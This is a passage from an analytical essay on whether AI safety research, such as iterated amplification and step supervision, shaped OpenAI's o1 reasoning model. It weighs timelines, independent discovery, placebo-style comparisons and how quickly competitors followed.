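Christiano made the earliest proposals. He has pointed to an early 2015 post that described language-model agents in what he considers essentially their most plausible form today. In 2016 he proposed a way of "bootstrapping" AI, in which models trained with human feedback solve harder problems by writing out a chain of thought and splitting up the task. He joined OpenAI after finishing a doctorate in 2017, according to an interview on AXRP (2021).

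OpenAI itself soon published a version of the idea. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier parts of it. Christiano and Amodei also presented the method on OpenAI's website as a way for people to supervise tasks that they cannot perform or judge directly. OpenAI's staff could read this case for breaking problems into pieces there from October 2018.

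| Event | Work began | Made public | Who could have known earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's post on agents | Unknown | Early 2015 | Unknown |
| Christiano's bootstrapping proposal | In outline, by early 2015 | 2016 | Readers of the 2015 post |
| Christiano and colleagues on amplification | Probably after Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 | October 2018 | OpenAI staff |
| GPT-3 | Before 2020 | May 2020 | OpenAI staff |
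| Step-by-step prompting by GPT-3 users | July 2020 | July 2020 | OpenAI staff who had discussed the idea |
| Cobbe and colleagues on verifiers | Unknown | October 2021 | OpenAI's mathematics researchers |
| Ought's essay | Unknown | April 2022 | Christiano, Uesato and others who discussed it or read a draft |
| Uesato and colleagues on step supervision | Unknown, but related work dates from 2020 | November 2022 | DeepMind staff |
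| Lightman and colleagues on step supervision | Probably 2022 | May 2023 | OpenAI staff, and outsiders who gave advice |
| OpenAI's first convincing results on reasoning | Results came in mid-2023 | 2026, in Pachocki's essay | OpenAI staff |
| o1 | Experiments around 2020, main work from 2021 | September 2024 | OpenAI staff, and readers of press leaks from November 2023 |

The column for when work began matters most, but it has the most gaps. Sorting by starting date instead of publication date can reverse the order of events. o1 came out more than two years after Ought's essay, but by McGrew's account, OpenAI's work on reasoning began first.

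### The answer depends on where the list starts

Someone who starts the timeline in 2016 will conclude that safety researchers came first, because Christiano's proposal from that year predates GPT-3 by four years. It also predates the transformer, the type of neural network that GPT-3 and its successors use.

Someone who starts the list in October 2021 will conclude the opposite, because Cobbe and colleagues published their verifier paper more than five months before Ought's essay and were trying to raise math scores. If the list starts with Ought's essay in April 2022, safety researchers are first again, because both studies of step supervision came later.

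These lists are all accurate. They differ because "the idea" could mean writing out steps, checking solutions or supervising each step. A claim about written steps should start with Christiano's posts, and a claim about step labels should start with the first known plan to collect them. A list could also start much earlier, since teachers have long asked pupils to show their work. The moderator of Lightman's 2023 talk said she tells her son, then in seventh grade, to "honor the process" when he rushes to the answer.

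### How dates mislead

Lightman and colleagues published their study six months after Uesato and colleagues. If they began it in response to the earlier paper, they had only those six months to find people who could judge competition mathematics and have them label solutions. Lightman said they spent a long time working out whom to use with OpenAI's human-data staff. They ended up with doctoral students in mathematics and physics who wanted something like a teaching assistant's job that paid a little more. The project then collected about a million step labels on 100,000 solutions, and OpenAI released most of the labels.

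If a student marks one step a minute for ten hours a week, a million labels would take one student about 1,700 weeks, so 64 students would need six months for the labelling alone. These rates are invented, but they suggest that the project began before DeepMind's paper came out. If so, the paper can't have prompted the project. It could still have affected later stages, such as which comparisons the team ran. The two teams may also have talked before either published.

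It is harder to say whether the project began before Ought's essay. Lightman joined OpenAI in about early 2022 and the essay appeared that April, so either order is possible. The released dataset records when each labeller submitted their work, so anyone can use it to find out when the labelling began, but not when somebody first suggested the project.

Private contact makes publication dates even less reliable. Ought thanked Uesato and Christiano for discussions before April 2022, so neither had to wait for the essay. A story McGrew told Sequoia Capital shows how misleading public dates can be. Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, three months before OpenAI released its own, Operator. Friends asked McGrew whether he had seen it coming. He and his colleagues had worked on the idea together before some of them left to found Anthropic. One person from that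 project went to Anthropic, and another developed Operator. Both products came from the same work several years earlier, though from the release dates alone OpenAI seems to have copied a competitor.

Contact can also result from a decision, because a team that has already decided to label steps will look for someone who has done it before. Lightman and colleagues thanked Uesato for feedback or discussion, which we would expect whether Uesato gave them the idea or they had already decided to label steps and wanted help.

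Sometimes two groups turn to the same subject because of a common cause. For reasoning, the likeliest one is that language models improved. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page by the writer Gwern Branwen, includes a simple model of why this matters. If a problem has $n$ steps, any mistake ruins the answer, and a language model gets each step right with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{correct answer}) = p^n$$

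With five steps, raising $p$, the chance that each step is correct, from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the chance of a correct answer from 59% to 95%. With 20 steps, the chance rises from 12% to 82%. So a better model can quite suddenly make long written solutions worthwhile for everyone who has access to it. Safety researchers would then see an opportunity to test process supervision, and the mathematics team would see a way to raise its scores. The two groups' work would appear at about the same time even if they never spoke to each other.

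Hindsight also biases the table. Christiano's 2016 proposal is near the top because o1 succeeded, but safety researchers had other proposals at the time. Christiano and Amodei compared amplification with debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges, and wrote that OpenAI had explored these methods only in a preliminary way. If the breakthrough had come from models that argue with each other, the table would start with debate.

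With enough proposals to choose from, it is almost certain that at least one will resemble what later worked. Suppose safety researchers had made 20 proposals, and each had a 10% chance of resembling whatever eventually worked. The chance that at least one would seem to have predicted it is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%.

The match between amplification and o1 is also only partial. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems without any external reward, by combining the answers to smaller questions. According to Pachocki, OpenAI rewarded o1 for its final output. Both methods have the system work through intermediate steps, but so do many methods that nobody proposed for safety. It would be fairer to decide first what counts as a match, and then look for everyone who proposed a method that meets that standard.

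### Independent discovery

Christiano himself doubts that chain of thought depended on any one person. In 2023, when he defended sharing information about agents, he reported that people at OpenAI had discussed chain of thought before the company trained GPT-3, and that it appeared independently several times within two months of the model's release. He thinks it didn't spread further at the time because it did not yet work very well and few people had access to GPT-3.

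*NN Inner Monologue* gives a similar date. In July 2020, early users of GPT-3 noticed that it failed at simple multiplication. Some who were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the model, found that it could often get the answer if they wrote a scene in which a character solved the problem step by step. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, later found the same trick, and academic groups then published versions of it as "scratchpad" and "chain-of-thought".

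Branwen writes that nobody predicted the trick and that users discovered it only after the release. Christiano's account differs, but the two can be reconciled. Christiano had expected future models to solve harder problems by writing out their thinking, which is not the same as predicting that GPT-3 would do so when a player set up the right scene. Branwen also would have had no way of knowing about a private discussion at OpenAI.

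Some of the early discoveries may not have been independent of safety research. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong from GPT-3's first months, describes an experiment in AI Dungeon. Its author asked GPT-3 how to add up a list of numbers by repeating a simple operation, then followed its suggestions, using one copy of the model to return the first number and another to keep a running total. "Amplify" is Christiano's term, and the author called the idea unoriginal, so at least one early experimenter probably got the idea from safety writing.

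Christiano also doesn't say who discussed chain of thought inside OpenAI before GPT-3. He and his colleagues are obvious candidates, since he worked on alignment there and had been proposing something similar since 2016. If it was them, safety researchers had the idea first within the company, but GPT-3's users would still have found it that summer without their help. Christiano had a reason to emphasise how easily others find such ideas, because he was answering people who worried that sharing information about agents would speed up AI, but the public discoveries of July 2020 support his claim.

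Independent discovery is common in science. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. Robert Merton, who had studied 264 cases with Elinor Barber, argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern. Of those cases, 179 had two discoverers and the rest had more. Merton thought it happens more often than the record shows, because scientists who learn that someone else was first often drop the work without publishing it.

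We can't use lists like these to estimate what share of all discoveries happen more than once, because their compilers were looking for the ones that did. The number also depends on how similar two discoveries must be to count as the same one. For example, amplification, chain-of-thought prompting and process supervision could count as one discovery or three.

More recently, Michaël Bikard has looked for simultaneous discoveries by finding papers from about the same time that later researchers repeatedly cite side by side. The two studies of step supervision fit that description, although OpenAI's team had read DeepMind's paper and talked to two of the researchers behind it. Candidates found this way therefore need a separate check for contact between the teams.

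For o1, this research makes it likely that somebody would have built a reasoning model even if safety researchers had never written about the subject, but it doesn't show how much later. When several people find an idea within two months, as happened with step-by-step prompting, none of them can have sped up its discovery by much. The full training method behind o1 was much harder to develop than a prompt, so the first person to make it work could have sped up its discovery by more.

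### Putting other work in the place of safety research

Economists and medical researchers often check a method with a placebo test. They replace the supposed cause with something that should have no effect, then run the same analysis. If they still find an effect, they can't use the method to tell real causes from false ones.

The same check works on dates. We can put research with no safety purpose in the place of Christiano's and Ought's work and see whether it fits the chronology equally well. There are three good candidates:

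- AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. DeepMind published its method in January 2016, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol that March.
- STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in March 2022, has a language model write out its reasoning for many problems. The researchers keep the reasoning that leads to correct answers, train the model on it and repeat.
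- Minerva, which Google announced in June 2022, is a language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text. It writes out its solutions step by step.

| Work | Made public | Before OpenAI's main work on reasoning in 2021? | Before o1? | What it shares with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's proposal | 2016 | Yes | Yes | Solves harder problems by writing out steps |
| AlphaGo | January 2016 | Yes | Yes | Reinforcement learning, and better results from more computation per move |
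| Ought's essay | April 2022 | No | Yes | Readable steps |
| STaR | March 2022 | No | Yes | A model learns from its own reasoning when the answer is right |
| Minerva | June 2022 | No | Yes | Step-by-step solutions in mathematics |

The dates fit the substitutes, AlphaGo and STaR, about as well as they fit the safety work. AlphaGo is as early as Christiano's proposal and is also connected to o1 through Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlphaGo paper. STaR appeared nine days before Ought's essay and rewards only final answers, the approach Ought argued against. The dates can't show that OpenAI followed STaR and not Ought, or the reverse, but OpenAI's disclosures about o1's training fit STaR much better.

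Evidence beyond the dates links Minerva to OpenAI's mathematics team. Lightman included Minerva in his account of the history behind the step-supervision study, along with the 2021 verifier paper and chain of thought. He said it had solved 50.3% of the MATH problems, the best result before GPT-4, and that its large collection of mathematical text had helped. His own team also used such a collection.

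Strictly speaking, these are rival explanations, not placebos, since any of them may have influenced o1. The LessWrong post about AI Dungeon is closer to a true placebo. It appeared before OpenAI's main work on reasoning, and its author split a problem into written steps and suggested that GPT-3 might be better at checking answers than producing them. Its date and content make it look like a precursor to both the verifier paper and o1, but there is no sign that anyone on either project read it. A commenter on the post noted that The Atlantic covered it in April 2026, by which time reasoning models were already famous.

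The placebo test doesn't show that safety research had no effect. Safety work and game research overlapped. Christiano and colleagues called amplification closely related to expert iteration, the approach behind AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero. A researcher at OpenAI could have drawn on both traditions.

But the test does show that the order of events is weak evidence of influence. If safety research inspired o1, it must have come first, so the chance of finding that order is 100%. If it didn't inspire o1, the chance is still very high, because safety researchers had been writing about AI for years before o1. Assuming a 95% chance in that case, the likelihood ratio is about 1.05, which would raise a 20% probability of influence to only 21%.

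### What dates can establish

Dates are much better at ruling out causes than at establishing them. If McGrew is right that OpenAI began its main work on reasoning in 2021, then none of Ought's 2022 essay, the DeepMind study, STaR or Minerva can have started it. Ought could still have influenced a later decision, such as the one to collect step labels.

Someone investigating the claim would learn more from asking Christiano and Amodei about 2019 and 2020 than from establishing who read Ought's essay. Christiano's posts and the 2018 work on amplification are early enough to have influenced the main work. Both men were at OpenAI when it trained GPT-3, but they had left by the time the main work was under way.

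Dates can also support a claim when a specific decision soon follows a specific contact. Suppose a safety researcher met a research manager in March, and the manager approved a budget for step labels within a month. If the meeting persuaded the manager, the chance of approval within a month might be 50%. If the meeting had no effect and the approval could have come in any of 24 months, the chance is about 4%. The likelihood ratio is 12, which is substantial evidence.

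The ratio falls quickly if the investigator can choose among many meetings. With ten meetings spread at random over the two years, the chance that at least one took place in the month before the decision is about 35%, even if none had any effect. If one of the ten did persuade the manager, the chance is about 66%, so the ratio is only about 2. An investigator should therefore list all the known contacts, including those that led to nothing, before checking the date of the decision.

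The public record has no such pair of dates for o1. Zaremba encouraged the step-supervision team to collect more data, but nobody has said when, or whom he had been talking to. The dates of Uesato's conversations with the team are also unknown. Either could become good evidence if someone found a calendar entry or an email.

### How quickly other companies followed o1

Competitors caught up with OpenAI within months, which helps put an upper limit on how much time anyone's influence on OpenAI could have saved. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 in November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day in January 2025, and Anthropic followed in February. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, and that reasoning then spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic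 within a few months.

Suppose that, without safety researchers, OpenAI would have released o1 a year later, in September 2025. If DeepSeek would have released R1 in January 2025 anyway, the first reasoning model would have come out only four months later than it did. Influence on one company can't bring a technology forward by more than that company's lead over its nearest independent competitor.

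The difficulty is that the competitors may not have worked independently. If they started only after they saw o1, a later o1 would have delayed them too, and the short gap shows only that reasoning models are easy to copy. Brown's story of a competitor that changed its whole research agenda after o1 suggests that at least one company depended on OpenAI's example. Competitors may also have had an earlier hint from Reuters, which reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve grade-school mathematics problems. A company that took the report seriously would have had a year to work on a similar model before DeepSeek's preview came out.

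DeepSeek is the best evidence on the other side. In February 2024, seven months before o1, its researchers published the reinforcement learning algorithm they later used for R1, and were already applying it to mathematics. They might have reached something like R1 without o1, although knowing that OpenAI had succeeded probably made them more willing to devote computing power to it.

Lack of the idea doesn't seem to have delayed the work. Christiano says OpenAI's staff discussed chain of thought before GPT-3, which came out more than four years before o1. While training o1, OpenAI's researchers already knew that they wanted the model to use tools, for example to run code, as part of its chain of thought. McGrew said that this was difficult to build and took about six months, until o3. Someone who had suggested tool use a few months earlier might not have changed when it arrived.

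A safety researcher who only passed on the idea of written reasoning probably saved OpenAI very little time. Someone who supplied working tools, labelled data or computing power could have saved more. If DeepSeek developed its reasoning model largely independently, even that help would have brought reasoning models forward by a few months at most. If DeepSeek needed o1's example, the help could have brought them forward by longer, perhaps a year. Several years is hard to believe, because many groups were already training language models on mathematics.
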